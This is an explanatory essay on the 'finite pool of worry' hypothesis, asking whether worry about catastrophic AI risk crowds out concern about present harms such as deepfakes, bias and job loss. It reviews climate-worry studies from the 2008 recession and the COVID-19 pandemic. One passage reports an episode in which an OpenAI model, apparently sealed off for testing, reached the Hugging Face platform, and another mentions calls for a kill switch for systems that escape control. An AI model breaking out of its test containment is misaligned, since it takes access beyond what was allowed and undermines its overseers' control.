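# The finite pool of worry and competition among AI harms for public attention

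## Worry, attention and priority: the terms of the question

The finite pool of worry is a hypothesis from the psychology of risk that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on some version of it. Some critics hold that talk of AI wiping out humanity takes concern away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud, faked images and biased decisions. Some people who fear a catastrophe have the reverse complaint, that governments focus on everyday harms and never address the larger threat.

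The dispute over which AI harms deserve attention intensified in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks such claims may work as a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. By contrast, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), complains in *The current bottleneck is political will* that most decision-makers are "busy regulating bias and deepfakes" while companies race to build systems more capable than humans. He does not consider deepfakes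 or bias trivial, but he wants a better balance.

Writers differ on which resource is scarce. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the suspicion he wants to refute in terms of newspaper space, where an inch spent on extinction is an inch not spent on plagiarism or water use. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* starts with people's limited attention for AI and soon moves on to lawyers' drafting work and politicians' time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites "increasingly limited resources" in urging policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. Newspaper space and working hours are necessarily limited, but only evidence can settle whether worry, which is a feeling, is limited in the same way. Not everyone accepts that a choice is necessary.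 Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wanted people to talk about both existential risks and more immediate harms.

### What "concern" can mean

**Worry** is a feeling attached to a train of thought. McCaul and Goetz (2020), in *Worry*, a guide for the US National Cancer Institute, give the conventional definition as a chain of unpleasant thoughts and images that is fairly hard to control. They distinguish it from fear, which is brief and intense. A person can worry about cancer for a few minutes many times a day, but could hardly feel intense fear that often. Researchers can ask how much someone worries or how often, and McCaul and Goetz say they do not know whether the two measures should be combined into one score.

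**Perceived risk** is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It is only loosely related to worry. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found a weak correlation between the two even when both were measured for the same hazard. McCaul and Goetz put the usual correlation across health studies at about 0.30, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, differences in perceived risk account for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in worry.

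Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, show how researchers can keep the measures apart. They had 94 people rate 32 health threats, from head lice to a serious heart attack. Participants judged how likely they were to get each condition, how fearful they were of it and how serious it would be, each on a separate scale. In a pilot with 116 other people, the correlation between likelihood and fear ranged from about 0.22 for strep throat to 0.54 for cancer. (The question concerned fear, which McCaul and Goetz would not call worry. Surveys often blur the two.)

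**Attention** is what people give a subject through reading time, news coverage, searches and posts. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, measured it by counting how often Americans shared Facebook links about climate change or global warming. Such a count doesn't measure feelings, since people may share an article to mock it or worry a great deal about the climate without sharing anything.

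**Priority** is the place a harm gets when people or institutions must rank harms or choose among them. Ferrer and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they could abolish some of the 32 conditions but not all, and allowed no more than four at each level of priority. Once a level was full, participants could add a condition only by removing another. The conditions therefore had to compete, and one could lose its place even if concern about it had not fallen. Priority and concern can differ widely. In a June 2025 YouGov poll that Segerie cites, 47% of respondents expected AI to affect society negatively, but only about 1% named AI in Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem.

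Priority is related to worry and attention. When Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, asked experts and laypeople how much they wanted action on various risks, worry explained most of the variation between people, and judgments of probability largely explained worry. This finding is about individuals, whereas a ministry or a newspaper has priorities and limited attention but does not worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from human-like AI, makes the related point that evidence about what individuals fear does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

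An invented example shows how the four can change independently. Marta worries that someone will make deepfakes of her teenage daughter. She rates her worry at 5 out of 7 and the chance of it happening this year at one in fifty. In March the hospital in her town closes, and for weeks she reads about nothing else. Her attention to deepfakes drops to almost nothing, but when a pollster calls, she gives the same two ratings. In May a neighbour tells her what it was like to find deepfakes of her own child. Marta's worry rises to 6. Her estimate stays the same because she had already taken the neighbour's case into account, and she reads no more about deepfakes than before.

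In June a computer scientist on the radio persuades her that the chance of AI killing most of humanity is nearer one in twenty than one in a thousand, but she worries no more than before. Sjöberg suggests a distinction between abstract hazards and concrete ones that people can sense, which may explain why a high probability can fail to worry someone. In September her firm buys software that does half her work, and her worry about losing her job rises from 2 to 7. If she now has to name, in a survey, the AI harm she most wants the government to tackle, she names lost jobs. Deepfakes fall from first place to second, though she is as worried about them as she was in August. Displacement, a fall for one harm caused by a rise for another, has occurred in her priorities but not in her worries. A news report that took such answers to mean the public no longer fears deepfakes would be wrong about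 her.

### Present harms, catastrophe and what falls between

In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours a cautious approach, sorts AI critics' worries into "two big buckets": acute harms, and existential or long-term threats. Most of the debate uses a similar division.

Present harms are harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes in politics. Lennard is equally troubled by data centres and AI in war. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

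The wording matters more for catastrophe, because few people have a settled picture of it. The one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023 mentioned only extinction. A survey of 1,580 AI researchers, which Alexander cites, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and over half put the chance at 10% or more. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* defines existential risk to include anything that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. If a disaster killed ten million people and humanity recovered, it would be a catastrophe, but none of these wordings would cover it. A percentage from one question therefore cannot be used to answer another.

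AI-assisted cyberattacks fit neither class cleanly. Ball describes an episode in which an OpenAI model, supposedly sealed off for testing, got into the data platform Hugging Face. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to this episode. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead saw a company that had switched off its usual safeguards and mistakenly left a route to the internet open. The episode can be partly a warning of extinction and partly an ordinary security failure, since, as Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues, existing models could do much more damage without any system matching humans at every task. American legislators already discuss the two concerns together. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports calls for a "kill switch",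 a remedy for systems that escape control, in the same discussion as hacking.

Very large job losses are hard to classify for a different reason. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, counts economic destabilisation among the "real risks" that people miss if they believe the warnings of doom. Some workers have lost jobs to AI, so unemployment is a present harm. Unemployment on a scale that destabilises a country is still a forecast, as extinction is, but unlike extinction it need not kill anyone.

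The classes may also be linked as cause and effect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which opposes talk of extinction, still warns that a race for AI weapons raises the risk of catastrophic war. In surveys, a respondent who fears AI-aided cyberattacks may be thinking of an emptied bank account or a dead power grid, and unless the question specifies which, the answer is not evidence about either class.

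### How researchers look for displacement

Showing displacement requires showing that a rise in one number caused a fall in another, not just that both happened. Research designs differ in how close they get to this.

A repeated cross-sectional poll puts the same question to a new sample of people each time. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (Climate Policy, 2020) uses data from such polls, covering more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. These data track a country's average mood well, but they cannot show whether the people who gained one worry are the same people who lost another, because nobody was interviewed twice.

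*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* used a panel survey, which questioned the same UK residents about climate change before the pandemic and again 14 months later. This design measures how each person's answers changed, but it does not isolate the cause. The paper notes that those 14 months also brought school strikes, Australian wildfires and a British net-zero law, any of which could have raised climate worry while the virus lowered it.

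A randomised survey experiment deals with that problem by choosing at random what each participant sees. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about technology, including a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The control group read the fourth, a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Because the groups differ beforehand only by chance, a difference in their later answers that is too large for chance to explain must come from the reading.

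The control text in this experiment, however, was an article about blocking the malicious use of AI, which would make results hard to interpret if someone used the same design to test whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about misuse. If readers of the warnings were less concerned than the control group, the warnings might have lowered their concern, or the article might have raised the control group's. Adding a group that read nothing would help to distinguish these explanations. Experiments of this type also tend to measure responses minutes after participants read a single text, which is very different from seeing headlines for years.

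Chance can produce a false alarm in any study design. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A team that compares ten AI harms on two measures runs 20 tests. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. Ferrer and colleagues planned many analyses and used a threshold of 0.001 when they calculated how many participants they needed. Preregistration also guards against false alarms. The team publishes its hypotheses and planned analysis before it sees the data, so readers can check whether the one harm that showed a drop is the one the team predicted.

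The opposite mistake is to read "no significant effect" as "no effect". Suppose two experiments test whether a text about extinction lowers worry about deepfakes, measured from 1 to 7, and each finds an average fall of 0.05 points. One has 50 people per group, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.54. (If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.) The other has 2,000 people per group and an interval from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.04. Neither result is significant, but the small experiment is compatible with a fall of more than half a point, which would be substantial displacement, while the large one is compatible with a slight fall at most.

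Even the large experiment measures an average, which could be near zero if some readers' worry fell and others' rose. A researcher who wants to claim that displacement is negligible should decide beforehand how big a fall would matter, and then show that the interval excludes a fall that large.

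## The finite pool of worry and the rival idea that worry spreads

Climate researchers usually trace the finite pool of worry to *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events* (1991), by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. The article is about whether people would rather have two emotional events happen on the same day or on different days, not about worry. Linville and Fischer asked people about hypothetical gains and losses in matters such as money, study and social life. People generally preferred to have two losses on different days.

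The preference is a puzzle for prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. On the curve they later estimated, the pain of losing x dollars is proportional to x^0.88. Two separate losses of $100 then add up to 115 units of pain, while a single loss of $200 causes only 106, so people should prefer to get their bad news all at once. Linville and Fischer proposed that people have limited but renewable resources for coping with losses. A first loss depletes these resources, and a second on the same day hurts more because they have had no time to recover.

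This model may not support a pool of worry. The reserve is a capacity to cope, so someone whose reserve is low should be hurt more by a second loss. The finite pool of worry predicts nearly the opposite, that someone with a big new worry will worry less about old ones. The two ideas are compatible only if worrying uses up the reserve and stops when the reserve runs out. Choices between same-day and different-day losses cannot test that assumption.

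### Fourteen farmers in Argentina

Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, tested the idea on worry directly. In September 2002 they gave 14 farmers from the Argentine Pampas maps and descriptions of two pieces of farmland and asked what they would plant on each of the 12 plots the following season. The farmers then received a forecast of La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that tends to bring the region a dry spring, and repeated the exercise. Both times they rated their worry about four risks from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). The project also covered south Florida, but there it examined how farmers explain the climate and whether a tutorial helped them read forecasts.

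The table gives the farmers' average ratings. The totals are sums of the published averages.

| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and its effects on taxes | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Prices of crops at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

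Worry about politics fell even though the instructions said that the political situation was the same in both rounds. Hansen and colleagues took this as "some evidence" of a finite pool. The evidence is weak, partly because the fall was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Also, every farmer did the exercise first without the forecast and then with it, and no comparison group repeated it without one. Political worry might have fallen because the farmers were answering the same question a second time, after spending the afternoon thinking about maize.

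The rise in worry about input prices is harder to reconcile with a finite pool of worry. It was twice as large as the rise in worry about the climate and was significant at the 5% level. The report does not explain it. Perhaps farmers who expect a dry spring worry more about the money they are about to spend on seed and fertiliser. If so, one worry raised another in an experiment that researchers cite as evidence that worries displace each other.

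As further evidence, Hansen and colleagues reported that in both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. Neither correlation was significant at the 5% level, which with 14 people requires about 0.53 in either direction. The figures also compare one farmer with another, so they could reflect differences in circumstances rather than a limit on how much each farmer can worry. For example, a farmer on flood-prone land may have good reason to fear the weather more than the government, while a neighbour on higher ground may have good reason to fear the government more.

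### How a caveat became a finding

Weber (2006) brought the hypothesis to a wider audience in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, but her main argument does not use it. She argues that global warming frightens so few people because few have had the kind of experience with climate change that produces feelings such as dread, and that such feelings drive precautions far more than calculation does.

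Part of the evidence is an experiment with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 of the 50 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing. When people learned about the decks by drawing as many sample cards as they liked, 24% chose the safe deck for the draw that counted, compared with 72% when they saw pie charts of the same odds. People who learn from experience tend to give rare bad outcomes too little weight because they have seldom experienced one recently, though they overreact when they have just experienced one. On this account, a person can be unworried about a remote catastrophe even if no other worry has crowded it out. This could also explain why some people are calm about AI, so anyone who attributes their calm to competition from other worries has to rule it out.

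Weber mentions the pool only in her closing recommendations, where she warns climate campaigners that if they succeed in frightening people about warming, concern about other risks may fall. She advises them to consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind. She retells the result from Argentina, including the drop in political worry, but leaves out the rise in worry about input prices. She also says that fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seems to have reduced Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties, but gives no data. Even if polls showed such a drop, it could have been in priority or attention, with worry unchanged.

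Weber wrote that concern about other risks "has been shown to go down" as one worry grows, and credited Linville and Fischer. Fifteen years later, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, started from the premise that research had established the finite pool of worry, but found little sign of it in their own panel. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber herself, wrote in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that there was no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis. In their own data from the pandemic, attention to climate change fell as worry about the virus grew, but worry about climate change did not fall.

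### A fixed total, a partial trade-off or a ceiling

"Finite" can mean several things. Hansen and colleagues write "as if people had only so much worry to spend", which suggests a budget, while in Weber's version people have "only so much capacity for worry", which suggests a container that may be half empty. The difference matters because people with spare capacity can take on a new worry without losing an old one.

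In the strict version of the finite pool of worry, a person's total worry is constant. Suppose someone rates their worry about each of four threats at 6 out of 10, for a total of 24, and then rates a new threat at 8. The ratings for the original four must now add up to 16, so their average falls from 6 to 4. The drop can be uneven, but it cannot all come from one threat, because each was rated only 6.

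On the weak version, a rise in one worry lowers the others somewhat, but the total can still grow. Suppose each new point of worry lowers the others by a combined quarter of a point. The new worry, at 8, then lowers the old four by 2 points in total, so their average falls to 5.5 and the total for all five rises from 24 to 30.

On the ceiling version, worry about the old threats does not fall until the person nears a limit. If this person's limit is 30, the new threat would take the total to 32, so the old four must lose 2 points between them. Their average falls to 5.5, as it does on the weak version. This result therefore cannot distinguish a partial trade-off from a ceiling, but a smaller threat could. If the new threat had scored 4, the weak version would predict a slight fall in the average, to 5.75, while the ceiling version would predict no change, because the total of 28 would be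 under the limit.

This arithmetic treats ratings as measured quantities, but nobody knows whether a person who answers 8 is twice as worried as when she answers 4. The totals also depend on which threats the researcher listed. The farmers' total rose by 2.4 points, which counts against the strict version if those four risks were all they worried about. But they surely had other worries, and a defender of the strict version could say that worry about something the survey didn't cover, such as a sick child or an ageing tractor, fell by 2.4 points.

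The strict version also implies that whenever one threat goes away, worry about something else must rise to keep the total constant. Its users rarely mention this odd consequence. A woman who learns that a lump is benign, for example, should become more anxious about her mortgage. This may be true of some habitual worriers, but it seems unlikely to be true of everyone, and it would be fairly easy to check.

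The strict version is more plausible for time spent worrying than for intensity of worry. If worry is a train of unpleasant thoughts, as McCaul and Goetz define it, a person can hardly follow two at once, so an hour spent worrying about redundancy can't also be spent worrying about deepfakes. Even then, total worrying time can grow at the expense of sleep or work. Survey questions such as "how worried are you?" don't measure this time. People can be very worried about a dozen things in the sense that each would upset them if somebody mentioned it.

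The founding texts also leave open how fast the pool refills, or whether its limit is a lasting feature of a person. Linville and Fischer described renewable reserves, and their participants thought a few days between losses would help. If worry works the same way, researchers should look for displacement within hours or days, and two interviews a year apart could miss it. If the limit is lasting, displacement should show up in those interviews for as long as the new threat persists.

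The ceiling version has some support from research on people in difficulty. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress and sleep in young people, cites studies in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts. It also cites observations that pressing daily concerns may dilute climate anxiety, especially among people facing other serious adversity, but calls the evidence for the pool as a whole mixed. These findings are consistent with a limit that only heavily burdened people reach, but they could also have other explanations. For example, people living through a war may stop reading about the climate and answer survey questions about it with less feeling.

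If worry had a ceiling, a person's room for worries about AI would depend on the rest of her life. Someone with debts and a dying parent might be close to her limit before she had heard of any AI harm, while a comfortable enthusiast with few other worries could still worry about deepfakes, unemployment and extinction.

### How one worry could raise another

The best-known evidence for the rival idea, that worry spreads, comes from Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky's *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). They gave people short newspaper-style reports, one of which described a single person's death in some detail. The cause of death was leukaemia, fire or homicide, depending on the group. Readers then estimated how many people die each year from various causes, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not read about a death.

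Johnson and Tversky found that a sad story raised estimates for all the risks, regardless of how similar they were to the one in the story. They had expected the effect to be weaker for less similar risks, so that a story about leukaemia would raise estimates for leukaemia most, for other cancers less, and for accidents hardly at all. A happy story lowered estimates generally, by a comparable amount. The most likely explanation is that a sad story puts readers in a bad mood, which affects all their later judgments of danger, including those the story gave no information about.

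Because this experiment was randomised, it supports a causal claim that the farmers' ratings cannot. But readers gave their estimates shortly after finishing the story, and the effect may fade as their mood passes. The estimates also measure perceived risk, which is only loosely tied to worry, so a reader may think that more people die in fires without worrying more about fires. A report about human extinction is also very different from an account of one person's death, and it may not make anyone sad.

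Later work suggests that the particular emotion matters. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted nearly a thousand Americans to feel fear or anger about the September 2001 attacks. The frightened group gave higher estimates of risk than the angry group, even for hazards unrelated to terrorism, such as catching flu. If the same holds for AI, a frightening report about a system that escaped its operators could make the world seem more dangerous in general, while a report about a company that sold faked images of children could anger readers without making them more afraid of other things.

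Anger can still spread worry from one harm to another, though, through a **shared culprit**. When people learn that a company concealed one harm, they may reasonably think less of the company and expect more trouble from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI developer is careless. She thinks a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing some other serious accident and a careful one 5%, so her overall estimate is 9.5%. Then the developer has a privacy scandal of a kind she considers three times as likely at a careless firm. By Bayes' rule, her 30% becomes about 56%, and her estimate for the other accident rises to about 13%, even if she is in a good mood and has learned nothing about that accident itself.

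Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a real case of this type. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power well beyond the plant. People took it as a sign that the industry did not understand its own technology well. Unlike mood, a shared culprit should raise worry only about related risks, so a nuclear accident gives people reason to worry about other reactors but not about bridges.

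A third possible route is **priming**, which in political science means that news coverage changes the standards by which people judge their leaders. In experiments reported in *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed participants television news over several days, secretly edited so that some saw more stories about a chosen problem, such as weak national defences. Viewers who saw more defence stories later gave more weight to the president's handling of defence when rating his overall performance than other viewers did.

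Something similar could happen with AI. A man might give a chatbot company 8 out of 10 for usefulness and 3 for safety. If usefulness makes up 70% of his overall judgment and safety 30%, the company gets 6.5. After a month of stories about deepfakes, safety makes up 60% and the company gets 5, though his two ratings haven't changed. He may now listen more readily to warnings about the company's other products. That last step is conjecture, because Iyengar and Kinder's experiments were about judgments of politicians, not worry.

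Priming can also work against spread. The shares that different considerations have in a person's judgment add up to 100%, so if safety counts for more, something else must count for less. Heavy coverage of deepfakes might lead people to judge AI by whether it deceives people, and to give less weight to whether anyone could lose control of it. The same coverage could raise worry about AI as a whole while making catastrophe a smaller part of that worry.

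### Telling the ideas apart

The table shows what each idea predicts when worry about one threat rises and nothing else changes. "Independence" means that worry about one threat does not affect worry about others.

| | Displacement | Spread | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's worry about other threats | Falls; on the ceiling version, only near the limit | Rises | Stays the same |
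| Total worry | Constant on the strict version; otherwise rises by less than the new worry, or by the same amount if there is still room under a ceiling | Rises by more than the new worry | Rises by exactly the new worry |
| Which other worries change | Possibly any of them | All of them if mood is the cause; only linked ones if the cause is a shared culprit | None |
| What happens when the first worry fades | Others recover, if they had fallen | Others subside | Nothing |
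| Correlation between worries across people | Positive or negative | Positive or negative | Positive or negative |

The last row may seem surprising, but a finite pool of worry is compatible with the fact that people who worry a lot about one thing usually worry a lot about others. Suppose three people rate their worry about deepfakes and job losses. The first gives both a 2, the second gives both a 5 and the third gives both an 8. A wave of redundancies then raises everyone's worry about jobs by one point and lowers everyone's worry about deepfakes by half a point. Across the three people, the correlation between the two worries is a perfect 1 both before and after, even though worry about jobs has displaced some worry about deepfakes in each of them. The correlation reflects differences in how much each person worries in general.

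A better test is to follow the same people over time and check whether a person worries less than usual about deepfakes when she worries more than usual about jobs. Subtracting each person's average removes stable differences in temperament. A bad week at home can still raise all of a person's worries at once, which could be mistaken for one worry spreading to others, so the ideal study would also randomly assign who is exposed to the new threat.

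Researchers also need to state in advance what would count against each version. The strict version is fairly simple to test. A researcher could ask people to rate their worry about a long list of threats and about "everything else", then introduce a new threat and see whether total worry changes. A clear rise would refute the strict version, at least for worry as ratings measure it. Removing a threat would also test it, because the other worries would then have to grow if the strict version is right.

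The weak version is much harder to refute, because "somewhat" covers any fall, however small. Its supporters would first have to name the smallest fall they consider important.

The idea that worry has a ceiling is even easier to defend against contrary evidence, because whenever an experiment finds no displacement, someone can reply that the participants still had room for more worry. To prevent this, researchers should identify beforehand the people they believe to be near their limit, such as those with the highest total worry or serious troubles in their lives, and predict that existing worries will fall only in that group. They would also need to distinguish a person's limit from the top of the rating scale. A participant who has rated every worry 10 out of 10 can only repeat those ratings or lower them, so ordinary inconsistency in her answers will look like displacement. Comparing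 her with equally worried people who were not presented with a new threat would show how much of the fall the threat caused.

Evidence could also count against the idea that worry spreads. The mood explanation would be weaker if sad stories raised worry only about the threats they describe. The shared-culprit explanation would be weaker if a scandal at an AI company raised worry about floods as much as worry about the company's other products.

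A result of zero is the hardest to interpret, because displacement and spread can cancel out. Suppose that any frightening news lowers each of a person's other worries by half a point, and that news of a company's misconduct raises worry about everything else the company does by half a point. An experiment that used a deepfake scandal and measured worry about the same company losing control of its models would then find no change, and the researchers might conclude that the two worries are independent. To detect the two effects, they would also have to measure worry about something the company could not cause, such as an earthquake, which would fall by half a point.

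## What happened to other worries during the recession and the pandemic

Pollsters had been asking about climate change for years before the recession of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic each gave hundreds of millions of people something new and urgent to worry about. If the finite pool of worry is real, worry about the climate should have shrunk both times. Concern did fall during the recession, though there is another good explanation. During the pandemic, people placed climate change lower when they had to rank problems, but in most surveys worry about it fell slightly or not at all.

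### The recession of 2008

The share of Americans who saw climate change as a very serious issue fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, according to Pew Research Center polls cited in *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023). The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen linked such concern to unemployment in *Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change* (2011). When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and they were less likely to tell pollsters that global warming was happening. In California counties where unemployment rose, fewer people named the environment as the most important policy issue.

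*Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), by Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal, uses more than thirty years of opinion data. Scruggs and Benegal argued that the recession explained the sudden fall in concern better than media coverage, party politics or the weather. They expected concern to recover when the job market did.

Neither article shows that worry fell. Google searches measure attention, naming the most important issue measures priority, and asking whether the planet is warming measures belief, which can change without any change in worry. The 12-point fall in Pew's polls also occurred over three years in which much else happened, so it can't be attributed to the recession alone.

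In *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, Beiser-McGrath (2022) points out that studies following the same individuals through a downturn have typically not found that it lowers their concern about climate change. Ekinci and Van Lange mention that Americans may instead have been taking their views from politicians and commentators. E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* describes a broadcaster who told his audience in 2010 that support for climate policy was falling because people had learned that global warming was a left-wing hoax, and that unemployment had nothing to do with it. If messages like this spread while unemployment was rising, polls would show belief in global warming falling as joblessness rose, even if neither affected the other.

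*Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) may reconcile the conflicting results. In a large American panel, economic conditions meaningfully affected climate beliefs and concern only among people in the labour force. A survey that averages workers with pensioners could easily miss this effect.

Workers have two reasons to become less concerned about climate change in a recession. They have a new worry, which could displace the old one if the pool of worry is finite, and they have more to lose from climate policy. A man who fears for his job at a cement works may expect a carbon tax to eliminate it. He would rather the climate problem were exaggerated, so he finds reasons to think it is, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

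People who dread the cost of addressing climate change have a reason to deny that it is happening, but merely having no worry to spare gives them no such reason. Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes*, found that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that humans are changing the climate. This favours motivated reasoning over the finite pool of worry, although both could have been at work.

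The two explanations also suggest different remedies. In *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs advise governments to stress immediate economic benefits and correct mistaken beliefs about personal costs, especially in hard times. This should help if people are downplaying a problem because they fear the cost of addressing it. But if they have reached the limit of how much they can worry, making climate policy cheaper won't raise that limit.

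### Britain in lockdown

The pandemic was in some ways a better test because, as Beiser-McGrath argues, nobody could anticipate it, it hit both high- and low-status jobs, and it had nothing to do with environmental policy. According to E&E News, Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, expected early in the pandemic that climate attitudes would hold steady while voters' attention moved to the economy, but he warned that the last recession might be a poor guide.

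Evensen and colleagues surveyed UK residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Of the original sample, 67% (1,858 people) answered again. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average did not change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the future of the UK, 42% chose climate change and 43% chose COVID-19.

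Climate news from those 14 months, such as the school strikes, could have hidden an effect of the virus, so Evensen and colleagues asked people which events they had heard about. Any change in how serious people considered climate change was similar whether or not they had heard of a given event.

The date of the first survey remains a weakness despite this check. If concern climbed during the rest of 2019 and then dropped when the virus arrived, a comparison of April 2019 with June 2020 could show no change. The questions were also about seriousness and belief, not worry, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that future studies use measures closer to feeling.

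Beiser-McGrath used data from the British Election Study, which surveyed the same people in November 2019, just before the pandemic, and in June 2020. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (full priority for the economy) to 10 (full priority for the environment), and the average moved 0.26 points towards the economy. The share who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points, and the share who named the climate specifically fell by 0.5 points.

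All these changes were statistically significant, and Beiser-McGrath concludes that concern declined. But the questions measure priority, and someone who has just seen the economy shut down may want to protect the economy first and still fear floods as much as before. The results are therefore compatible with those of Evensen and colleagues from the same month.

Clean Energy Wire's *Climate change remains big public concern despite pandemic* (2020) reports a company's survey of 7,200 adults in seven European countries, conducted in December 2019 and June 2020. The share who considered epidemics the world's most pressing issue rose from 6% to 20%, while the share who chose climate change fell from 32% to 28%. Since climate change lost only 4 points, most of the 14-point gain for epidemics must have come from other answers. Worry about the climate barely changed, with 69% still "quite" or "a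 great deal" worried in June.

Beiser-McGrath also looked at whose priorities changed, and the finite pool of worry explains the results poorly, even as an account of priorities. People who had been unemployed before the pandemic and then found work moved towards prioritising the economy. Those who stayed unemployed moved towards prioritising the environment, though they presumably had at least as much reason to worry about money. Beiser-McGrath takes this as a sign that people were protecting a position they feared losing, a motive similar to the one in the cement worker's case.

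Changes in worry about living costs point partly the other way. People who had not expected to struggle with their bills before the pandemic, but expected to by June, moved strongly towards prioritising the economy, as the finite pool hypothesis would predict. But people who had been worried about living costs in November moved the same way whether or not they were still worried. If money worries had been crowding out concern for the environment, that concern should have risen among people whose money worries had eased.

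### A small fall in Norway

In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) used a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people who answered the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020, before the virus had reached Norway, and again a year later. Worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about a twelfth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers differ.

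Both men and women became less worried. People born before 1980 accounted for most of the fall, and worry did not change significantly among those born later.

So far this looks like modest support for the finite pool of worry. But Gregersen and colleagues also asked 2,065 of these people how much they worried that they or a family member would catch the virus. Hardly anyone in Norway can have been worrying about this in January 2020, so the level of worry in 2021 is a reasonable measure of how much it had grown. If worry about infection had displaced worry about the climate, climate worry should have fallen most among the people most afraid of infection. But worry about infection had no significant association with the change in climate worry.

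With 2,065 people, a correlation as small as about 0.04 would have been significant at the 5% level. The study would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.1, at which fear of infection would account for only 1% of the variation in how people changed. The differences by age don't fit the hypothesis either, because the younger Norwegians, whose climate worry held steady, were no less worried about the virus than most older groups.

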